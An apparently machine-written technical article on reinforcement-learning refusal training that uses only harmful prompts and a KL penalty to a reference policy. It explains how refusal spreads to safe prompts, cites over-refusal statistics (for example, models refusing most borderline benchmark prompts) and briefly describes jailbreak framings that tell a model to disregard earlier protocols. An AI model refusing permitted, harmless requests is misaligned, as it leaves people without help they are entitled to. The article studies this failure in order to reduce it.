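# Training refusals on harmful prompts alone with a KL penalty to a reference policy

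## What is harmful-only refusal training with a reference-policy anchor?

Harmful-only refusal training trains a language model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer runs reinforcement learning only on prompts the model should refuse, and rewards safe responses. The developer relies on a KL penalty to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. This penalty grows as the model drifts away from the reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model.

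### Policies, examples and rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses y to each prompt x, written π(y | x). The same weights produce the distribution for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change the probabilities of responses to another.

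Developers build the policy in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is different from following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows that gap by training on prompts paired with fixed example responses, raising the probability of every token in each response. Teaching refusal by SFT therefore requires example refusals.

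In reinforcement learning, the model trains on responses it generates itself, so it needs no example responses. A scoring rule or a second model assigns each response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In safety training, the reward can simply be a classifier's label of safe or unsafe.

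A reward has to be judged relative to its prompt, because a score that is good for a hard prompt may be poor for an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the long-standing method, does this by training an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less compute. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The trainer calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

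If a model samples eight responses to a harmful prompt, two safe (reward 1) and six unsafe (reward 0), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each safe response then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each unsafe one about −0.58, so the update makes the safe responses more likely and the unsafe ones less likely. If all eight had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the reward would contribute nothing to the update on that prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds no matter how many of the responses were wrong.

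### What the penalty measures

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the policy's probability. Suppose that on some prompt the reference policy answers 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, while the trained policy does each half the time. Treating "answer" and "refuse" as the only two responses, the divergence is

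0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the policy went on to refuse 99% of the time, the divergence would rise to about 2.22. The result also depends on the order of the two distributions. When the reference supplies the weights, the 50–50 case comes to 0.37. Reinforcement learning uses the version weighted by the policy. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, describes this version as punishing the policy for placing probability where the reference would not. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so the trainer samples responses from the policy, scores their tokens under both models, and estimates the divergence from the difference in log-probability.

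The reference policy is usually the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts, often the product of SFT, and its weights stay fixed during the run. (The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round.) Wang and colleagues write the whole objective as an average over a set D of training prompts:

J = average over x in D of [ expected reward of π on x − β × KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

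Here β, the KL coefficient, sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. In the formula above, that value turns a divergence of 0.51 into a penalty of about 0.02, while a safe response might receive a reward of 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO pipelines usually subtract the penalty from the reward, token by token, whereas the standard implementation of GRPO adds it directly to the training loss. Either way, the trainer computes the penalty on responses to the training prompts. The objective has an exact optimum, and its formula shows what this implies for all other prompts.

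### The recipe

With those parts in hand, the procedure is short.

1. Collect harmful prompts, meaning requests that the developer wants the model to refuse or redirect.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score the responses with a safety classifier, giving a high reward to the safe ones.
4. Subtract the KL penalty, weighted by β.
5. Update the weights, then return to step 2 with the changed policy.

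The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains an example of the first three steps. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that can respond with or without a visible chain of reasoning, on harmful prompts from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. In one version of the experiment, the reward was 1 if the classifier judged both the reasoning and the final response safe, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the team sampled eight responses per prompt and discarded prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe, because identical scores provide no training signal. This left 13,700 training samples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for the non-reasoning mode. The report's description of the experiment includes no KL penalty, so it is a better example of the prompts and reward than of the anchor.

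This kind of reward depends only on safety, so a curt refusal earns 1, the same as a reply that declines the dangerous part and helps with the rest.

Training on harmful prompts alone is appealing mostly because it is simpler than the alternatives. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a fuller setup, with 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones and a separate reward model that scores helpfulness on the harmless half. The paper states that this second reward model is there only to prevent over-refusal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) likewise pairs a moderation score for harmful prompts with a general preference model for harmless and ambiguous ones. Both designs require the developer to find suitable safe prompts, choose a second reward and balance it against the first. Training on harmful prompts alone avoids this work,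 and if the pipeline already has a KL penalty, that penalty seems to protect the model's other behavior with no extra effort.

Training recipes are less likely to include a KL penalty than they used to be. The penalty remains a normal part of RLHF, and Lambert cites a current open-source training library that uses a fixed β of 0.05. But many recipes for training reasoning models dropped it, and by 2026 it was disappearing from recipes for tool-using agents too. Lambert's examples include GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models. A team that starts from one of those recipes would have to add the penalty back.

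### Harmful, borderline and ordinary prompts

This training might damage the model's behaviour on safe prompts, which vary widely in how closely they resemble harmful ones. An ordinary prompt, such as one asking how to sort a list of names, has no resemblance to a harmful request. A borderline prompt is just as safe but shares words, topic or framing with something harmful.

The standard example of a harmless prompt that shares words with a harmful one comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contrasts killing a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, with killing a person. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) has a similar pair about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights and strangling a person. Prompts can also share a topic, as in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which matches a request to plan a fake charity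 with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. They can also share a framing. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get round a model's safety training, often through role-play or invented rules, and a harmless question can be framed the same way. One example in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, sets up a coded vocabulary and tells the model to disregard earlier protocols in order to ask why left-handed people might face bias at work.

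Refusing a safe prompt of either kind is over-refusal. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition common among developers, in which the model declines to help even though a safe and plausible answer exists.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

The basic measurement is the refusal rate, which is the share of safe prompts in a set that the model refuses. The rate means little without the name of the prompt set, because some sets are designed to provoke refusals more than others.

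XSTest is a small, handmade set of 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. The safe questions come in ten types, including homonyms, figures of speech, historical events and violence inside video games. The unsafe questions were made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, and they catch models that would otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything. Röttger and colleagues separate full refusals from partial ones, where a model refuses and then answers anyway. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22% when it ran with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal a weakness but that a good result proves little. Results from newer models support this warning, since Cui and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B already answered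 nearly all of the questions properly.

OR-Bench replaces that handwork with model-generated prompts, which allows a much larger set. Cui and colleagues had a lightly restricted model write harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrite each as five prompts that look dangerous but are safe. Three other models voted on whether each result was safe. The benchmark has 80,000 borderline prompts, plus 600 toxic ones as a check. A subset of about 1,000 contains only prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, so high refusal rates on it are partly due to how it was selected. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset.

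JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak are mainly for testing and training resistance to jailbreaks, but both also include benign prompts. JailbreakBench has 100 benign requests, matched by topic to 100 harmful ones. Vicuna, an open chat model, refused 9% of the benign requests, and Llama 2 refused more than 60%. Chao and colleagues call the benign set a sanity check and acknowledge that some of its requests are borderline enough for developers to disagree about the right response. WildJailbreak's benign training data is far larger, with 50,050 plain prompts that resemble unsafe ones in wording or topic and 78,706 that look like jailbreaks. Its benign test set has only 250 prompts in the original paper and 210 in the version the Qwen team used, and all of them imitate jailbreaks.

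A model can refuse few of the safe prompts in one of these sets and many in another. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found that Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest. Teuken-7B refused more in XSTest (11.1%) than in OR-Bench (4.6%).

All four sets consist mostly or wholly of borderline prompts because, as Cui and colleagues observe, prompts sampled at random from standard datasets produce very few refusals. A high refusal rate on OR-Bench is therefore weak evidence about ordinary requests. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of OR-Bench's safe prompts but 2.8% of the prompts in BOLD, a largely benign set drawn from Wikipedia text about people and groups. Capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, measure correct answers to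 questions that mostly look nothing like harmful requests, so a model could keep its score while refusing to say how to kill a Python process.

Measuring refusals also requires deciding which responses count as refusals. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" takes the least compute. The alternative is to have a second language model classify each response. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with their own labels on XSTest's safe questions and found large gaps. The figures below combine full and partial refusals.

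| Model tested | Labels by hand | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |

Changing the method of detecting refusals changes the measured refusal rates but not the ranking of the models. GPT-4 as a judge missed most of the partial refusals. Phrase matching overcounted refusals when GPT-4 was the model being tested. In one case, it counted advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because GPT-4 began by saying it was sorry to hear about the animal. Phrase matching works better when researchers fit the phrases to each model. Cui and colleagues did this using 10,000 sampled prompts per model, and their results differed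 from a GPT-4 judge's by 1.2% and 2.4% on the two models they checked.

Newer judges agree closely with one another on over-refusal. The two that Al Hasan and Biswas used, from different model families, had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal rates, but only 0.356 on how often models complied with harmful requests. Judges that agree can still share a mistake. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard classifier finds 98% of the refusals in the WildGuardTest test set, but about one in six of the responses it flags as refusals is not one. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the scoring, but a jump from 5% to 50% almost certainly does not.

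When every training prompt is harmful, the KL penalty is the only protection against unwanted changes in how the model responds to safe prompts. Anthropic's researchers ran into an early form of this problem in 2022. Developers have since tried strengthening the penalty, applying it elsewhere, adding safe prompts to the training data, and using rewards that count needless refusals as failures. With any of these changes, a model could still handle ordinary requests well and keep its exam scores while responding worse to borderline requests, so evaluating the recipe requires measuring all three separately.

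## What does the KL penalty constrain, and on which prompts?

The KL penalty constrains the model's responses to prompts in the training set. When all of those prompts are harmful, the penalty pulls the model towards the reference on the same prompts where the developer wants it to change. The objective has no term for safe prompts, where the developer wants to preserve the reference's behaviour. Both problems can be seen from the formula without running an experiment.

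### The optimum for a single prompt

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), as in the formula given earlier, the objective J is an average over the training prompts. Each prompt x contributes w(x) × J(x), where w(x) is its share of the training set and J(x) is its own expected reward minus its own penalty:

J(x) = sum over y of π(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

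Suppose for now that the model could respond to each prompt independently of all the others. The trainer could then maximise J(x) one prompt at a time, and Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, works through the steps. The probabilities of all the responses must sum to 1, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y | x) to zero gives

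r(x, y) − β [ ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0.

Only the reward and the log ratio differ from one response to the next. Solving for π and collecting everything else into a constant Z(x) leaves

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the only maximum because J(x) is strictly concave.

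This view of the penalty comes largely from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They read the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, training moves the policy towards a fixed target distribution, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

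Suppose, for illustration, that the reference refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time, and that refusing earns a reward of 1 and complying earns 0. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of refusing by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, and the policy refuses about 99.98% of the time. At β = 1 it is about 2.7, and the policy refuses about 40.5% of the time.

The success rate after training depends on the reference policy's success rate as well as on β. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) argues that, for this reason, β has no transparent meaning. To reach a success rate of 90%, a developer needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman suggests choosing the target rate first, estimating the reference's rate from samples, and calculating β from the two. A safety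 run normally uses one β for thousands of harmful prompts, including some that the reference almost always refuses and others that it almost never refuses.

### Prompts outside the training set

A prompt outside D, such as a request to sort a list of names, has weight w(x) = 0, so it adds neither reward nor penalty to J. Two models that respond identically to the harmful prompts get the same score even if one sorts the list and the other refuses. Raising β doesn't help, because β scales only the divergence computed on prompts in D.

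The objective does not determine whether the model will start refusing harmless requests, such as sorting a list. That depends on how training on one prompt changes the model's behavior on others through the shared weights, for instance when a harmful request and a harmless lookalike activate the same internal features.

The penalty can also have indirect effects through those weights. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned small models on mathematics and programming problems and found that unrelated behaviours drifted, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding a KL penalty reduced this drift on prompts the penalty didn't directly cover, probably because it kept the weights closer to their starting values.

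Harmful-only training is a harder case, though. A model can learn to solve equations without becoming more sycophantic, so a penalty can discourage sycophancy without giving up much of the learning. In harmful-only training, the divergence on the training prompts is mostly the new refusals, so a β large enough to keep the weights from changing would also stop the model from learning to refuse. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids this conflict by applying the penalty only to benign prompts.

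### What constant refusal costs

Even a penalty on safe prompts could be weak, because a model can start refusing every time with only a small KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference model refuses a prompt with probability p, and the trained model always refuses it but keeps the relative frequencies of the different refusals. Each refusal is then 1/p times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/p) nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). That is 1.6 nats if p is 0.2 and 4.6 nats if p is 0.01.

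Multiplying by β converts nats into reward. The table continues the illustration, with a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for complying.

| β | Optimal refusal rate if the reference refuses 20% | Optimal refusal rate if the reference refuses 1% | Penalty for always refusing, from 20% | Penalty for always refusing, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 2.7% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.6% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
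| 0.04 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 0.0016 | 0.0046 |

Only the two bottom rows use realistic KL coefficients. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.04 for one GRPO baseline and 0.001 for its runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also used 0.001, according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

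With β = 0.001, the KL penalty could be too weak to prevent refusals of a safe prompt even if training included it. Suppose the reference refuses the prompt 1% of the time, and the trainer gives it the same weight as a harmful prompt but no reward of its own. An update that made the model refuse it every time would add a penalty of 0.0046. If the same update raised refusals of one harmful prompt from 99% to 99.5%, it would add 0.005 to the reward, and the objective would go up. At β = 0.04 the penalty would be 0.18, so the objective would go down. This conflict arises only when the model can't change one behaviour without the other. If it could change them independently, the optimum would leave its behaviour on the safe prompt the same as the reference's at any β above zero.

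The KL divergence also depends on how often the reference already refuses. Constant refusal gives a divergence of 13.8 nats if the reference refuses the list-sorting request one time in a million, but 1.6 nats if it refuses a borderline question one time in five. A KL penalty on safe prompts would therefore protect ordinary prompts better than borderline ones, where over-refusal is most likely.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a model that learned a behaviour much like constant refusal while staying within a KL limit. The model played a teacher talking to a simulated student, and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral, earning 0.5. The experimenters first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't tune it, because the reward outweighed the penalty once the model found a good enough strategy,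 and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the model from learning at all. They switched to a hard limit on total divergence, of either 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the reference model, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student replied with empty messages. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. After that, the reference model itself would predict more empty turns, so continuing added almost no divergence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to these in 88.7% of comparisons. The paper recommends monitoring total divergence because the per-token average shrinks as the conversation gets longer.

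The KL penalty should work the same way for a stock refusal as for the teacher's silence, though silence isn't a refusal and the reference here was a base model with no chat training. Most of the penalty would come from the first few words of "I can't help with that", because the rest of the sentence is close to what the reference would write after them.

### What the penalty does well

The penalty is much better at preventing gibberish. A safety classifier might label a string of random tokens as safe, and the string would then receive the full reward. If the reference policy gives each token such a low probability that it adds 8 nats to the KL term, a string of 100 tokens adds 800 nats. The penalty is then 32 units of reward at β = 0.04, and 0.8 even at β = 0.001. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a related result for its own variant of GRPO, in which the penalty for abandoning normal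 reasoning over a fixed share of tokens grows at least in proportion to the length of the response.

Developers usually want the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) justifies it as a way to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Korbak and colleagues add that even with a perfect reward, plain reward maximisation would put all the probability on a single response if that response scored highest. In practice, text becomes repetitive and less fluent as training moves in that direction. The penalty also rules out any response with zero probability under the reference, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite.

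The KL penalty's protection can reduce performance even on the training prompts. When *PrAg-PO* (2026) raised β to 0.04 in mathematical training, the run took longer to collapse but reached lower accuracy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar trade-off when training a small model to summarise posts, and argues that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. This is a serious limitation for refusal training, because a five-nat shift towards declining to explain bomb-making incurs the same penalty as a five-nat shift towards a worse tone.

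### Collapse onto one refusal

A reward of 0 or 1 scores all safe responses alike, so a model that always repeats the same refusal gets the same reward as one that declines in many different ways. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy and shows how the KL penalty selects among these models. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference with unsafe responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. If the reference produces nine curt refusals for every one that explains the problem and suggests something safer, the filtered model does too.

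*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows that, at any β, the optimal policy gives responses with equal rewards the same relative probabilities as the reference policy does. So the ratio of curt refusals to helpful ones stays the same at the optimum, and lowering β won't change it.

That result needs the rewards to be exactly equal. If two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the higher-reward one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. This matters when the safety reward is a classifier's probability instead of its yes-or-no label. Suppose a one-line refusal scores 0.99 and a careful partial answer scores 0.97. At β = 0.04, that gap multiplies the reference policy's odds of the refusal over the partial answer by about 1.6. At β = 0.001,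 it multiplies them by about 500 million.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same optimum that the policy can't collapse onto a few responses, because every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability. Every such response does keep some probability, but one with a probability of 10^-43 will almost never be sampled, so the policy can still collapse in practice.

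Training may also make the responses less varied well before it nears the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse gradient ascent on expected reward with no penalty. In their idealised setting, the push on each outcome equals its probability times its advantage. If one refusal has a probability of 10% and another 5%, and both have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets twice the push and the gap between them grows. This drift slows as the model approaches constant refusal and the advantages shrink towards zero. A KL penalty opposes the drift, but the push from the reward still scales with each outcome's probability.

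The result also depends on what the model can represent. Matching the filtered model requires the right probability at every branch of every possible response, whereas repeating one sentence is easy. Dymetman tested this on a toy model that writes three-token sequences and earns a reward when the first token matches the last. The model chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it can't learn the rule properly. Nine sequences earn the reward, and three of them repeat a single token. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on those three, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six rewarded sequences.

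A large language model is far more flexible than this toy model, and Dymetman presents the general claim as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. But the penalty does little to prevent such a collapse. Suppose the reference refuses 20% of the time and one stock sentence makes up half of those refusals. A policy that always uses that sentence has a KL divergence from the reference of ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, compared with 1.6 for a policy that always refuses but keeps the full range of refusals. At β = 0.04, the difference adds less than 0.03 to the penalty subtracted from the reward.

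### Forward and reverse KL

These penalties are low because the trainer uses the reverse KL, the standard version, which weights the divergence by the policy's probabilities. A response that the policy has stopped producing therefore adds nothing to the penalty. The forward KL weights by the reference's probabilities instead, so the penalty is large when the policy abandons a response that the reference often gives.

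For the harmful prompt that the reference refuses 20% of the time, the reverse KL stays below about 1.6 nats however close the policy gets to refusing every time. The forward KL is about 6.4 nats at a refusal rate of 99.98% and grows without limit as the rate approaches 100%. GX-Chen and colleagues also give the formula for the optimal policy under a forward penalty. With these numbers and β = 0.1, that policy refuses about 92% of the time. This is a worse result on a harmful prompt, since the model would still comply about 8% of the time, but the same resistance to change would be welcome on a safe prompt.

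Huang and colleagues measured the difference while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They continued training from the best checkpoint of an earlier run, saved just before scores on new problems began to fall, and used it as the reference. Penalties with β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A β of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving. As β increased, the reverse KL fell sharply while the forward KL fell much more slowly, which is consistent with the model keeping to familiar solutions but using fewer of them.

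Researchers disagree about how much of this to blame on the reverse KL. Huang and colleagues call it "mode-seeking" because it favours a narrow group of likely responses, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* also traces the loss of diversity to this property. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this textbook account holds when a model is too simple to match its target. A flexible model can match a varied target under either forward or reverse KL, so it matters more whether the target is varied at all, which depends on β, the rewards and the reference's probabilities. The textbook account does work for Dymetman's toy model, which has very limited memory. The dispute matters less for refusals, because both accounts predict collapse at low β and neither implies that the reverse KL penalises constant refusal heavily.

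### What the training code actually penalises

Many training runs don't optimise the reverse KL they report. The trainer can estimate this divergence from samples in different ways. The simplest estimate, K1, is the log ratio ln(π/π_ref) for the sampled response, which on average equals the reverse KL. Another, K3, adds π_ref/π − 1, which averages to zero, so K3 has the same average as K1 but is usually less noisy.

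A correct estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong update, as Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the weights changes both the log ratio of each response and which responses the policy samples. If the developer adds the estimate to the training loss and uses automatic differentiation, the resulting gradient includes only the first effect. With K1, this gradient averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise to training and does nothing to hold the policy near the reference. With K3, the gradient is that of the forward KL. Tang and Munos found such implementations in widely used open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

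Shah and colleagues tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems. Adding the KL estimate to the reward, as PPO pipelines usually do, avoids differentiating it but causes other problems when the estimator is K3.

| Estimate | Where the trainer adds it | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
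| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased, like a forward KL at each token | Stable |

GRPO uses the last combination. The forward KL penalizes dropped responses heavily, but the trainer still relies on the policy's own samples. In the running example with β = 0.001, the forward optimum complies about once in 1,250 responses, and the pull back towards complying comes almost entirely from those rare samples. A group of eight will nearly always contain none. The same would happen with a safe prompt that the model had begun to refuse almost every time, because the samples used to compute the penalty would hardly ever include the missing answers.

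The choice of estimator also affected performance outside the training data. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, with average relative gains of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the reverse pattern, with gains of 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. Shah and colleagues took these scores from capability benchmarks and did not measure how either model handled ordinary or borderline requests.

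## Why does refusal spread from harmful prompts to safe ones?

Training data containing only harmful prompts fits the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse everything" equally well, and neither the reward nor the KL penalty can distinguish between them. The rule the model learns depends on how much of its internal computation harmful and safe prompts share, and on which of the many equally good solutions the optimiser happens to reach.

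### A toy model

A model with only three weights is enough to show the problem. This one only decides whether to refuse, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Its refusal logit (the logarithm of the odds of refusing) is the sum of the weights that apply to a prompt. The bias applies to every prompt, the topic weight applies when a prompt mentions something alarming, and the intent weight applies when the user wants to do harm. All three apply to a harmful prompt. Only the bias and topic weight apply to a borderline prompt, which mentions something alarming without harmful intent, and only the bias applies to an ordinary prompt.

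Suppose the reference policy has a bias of −4.6 and a weight of 1.6 on each of the other two features. It then refuses 1% of ordinary prompts, 4.8% of borderline prompts and 20% of harmful ones.

The optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusing a harmful prompt by exp(1/β), which adds 1/β to the logit. At β = 0.1, training has to add 10. Any changes to the three weights that sum to 10 achieve this, with the same reward and the same penalty.

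| How training divides the added 10 | Harmful prompts refused | Borderline prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the bias | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Equally over all three weights | 99.98% | 97.5% | 22% |
| Equally over topic and intent | 99.98% | 88% | 1% |
| All on intent | 99.98% | 4.8% | 1% |

The developer wants the last row, but gradient descent produces the second row. All three weights contribute to the harmful logit in the same way, so they get the same gradient at every step and rise together.

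Raising β reduces the total but doesn't change how training divides it. At β = 1, training adds only 1 to the harmful logit. The refusal rate rises to just 8.9% on borderline prompts and 1.4% on ordinary ones, but it reaches only 40.5% on harmful ones.

Using more varied harmful prompts doesn't stop refusal from spreading to safe ones. Suppose half of the harmful prompts avoid alarming words. Topic then no longer predicts anything, so the optimiser leaves its weight unchanged and puts 5 on the bias and 5 on intent. Refusals of borderline prompts fall to 88%, but refusals of ordinary ones rise to 60%. Harmful intent is present in every training prompt, as the bias is, so the optimiser can't distinguish the two using harmful prompts alone.

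Safe prompts can limit which weights training changes. If the developer holds behaviour on ordinary prompts fixed, the bias can't move, so training splits the 10 between the topic and intent weights, and the model still refuses 88% of borderline prompts (third row of the table). If the developer also holds behaviour on borderline prompts fixed, only the intent weight can change, and borderline refusals stay at 4.8%.

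The equal split depends on all three signals being equally strong. If the topic signal were twice as strong as the other two, gradient descent would put two-thirds of the change on that signal, and the model would refuse 99.5% of borderline prompts. If the intent signal were twice as strong instead, the model would refuse about 58% of them. How far refusal spreads in a real language model therefore depends on what the model picks up from harmful prompts, which has to be measured.

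### Refusal triggers

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless material. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Making a video and the phrase "can you help me" are both harmless, but fine-tuning on this prompt pairs them with a refusal too. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

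To extract the harmless events from each harmful training prompt, the researchers asked GPT-4o to list them, then to rewrite the prompt so that it kept those events but not the harmful content. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They then sent the rewritten prompt back to GPT-4o and repeated the extraction if it didn't answer.

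They also made three more versions of each trigger, each less like the original than the last. Level 1 is a paraphrase that keeps every person, object and action. Level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. At level 3, the filing cabinet example loses the cabinet and becomes a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these prompts. The model was an "uncensored" version that had refused very little before this round of SFT. In the last column, the training also included Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, which carried 80% of the weight in the loss.

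| Version of the trigger | Before training | After harmful-only SFT | After SFT with Alpaca added |
|---|---|---|---|
| As extracted | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The harmful-only column is weak evidence about triggers in particular, because a model that had learned to refuse nearly everything would produce the same numbers. The last column is better evidence. Adding everyday instructions made the model refuse more selectively, and its refusals became clearly less frequent as prompts got further from the training prompts. This is roughly what the toy model predicts when ordinary prompts keep the bias fixed but the topic weight can still rise.

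Xue and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 with a variant of SFT in which each training refusal comes after a few words of compliance. Training on harmful prompts alone raised refusals of the extracted triggers from 22.18% to 94.73%, and refusals of the level 3 versions from 3.21% to 61.85%. Even without safe data in training, the model refused the level 3 versions less often than the triggers, though part of this gap existed before training. Both experiments detected refusals by matching stock phrases.

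Xue and colleagues also examined the same Llama 2 model's internal representations of prompts from Koala, a collection of general chatbot questions. They compared each prompt with its nearest 5, 10, 15 or 20 triggers, using the cosine similarity between final-token representations, averaged over layers 15 and above. The Koala prompts that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This is a correlation, and the refused prompts may have differed in other ways too, but it suggests that resemblance to the triggers matters even among fairly ordinary requests. This is presumably why Xue and colleagues went on to use the triggers as safe training prompts.

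Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a more controlled test that kept the prompts the same and varied which word was paired with refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand everyday instructions and 256 harmful prompts, each containing one of the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Every response to a harmful prompt explained what was wrong with the request. In each of five versions of the data, the responses to prompts containing one chosen word also opened with a stock refusal.

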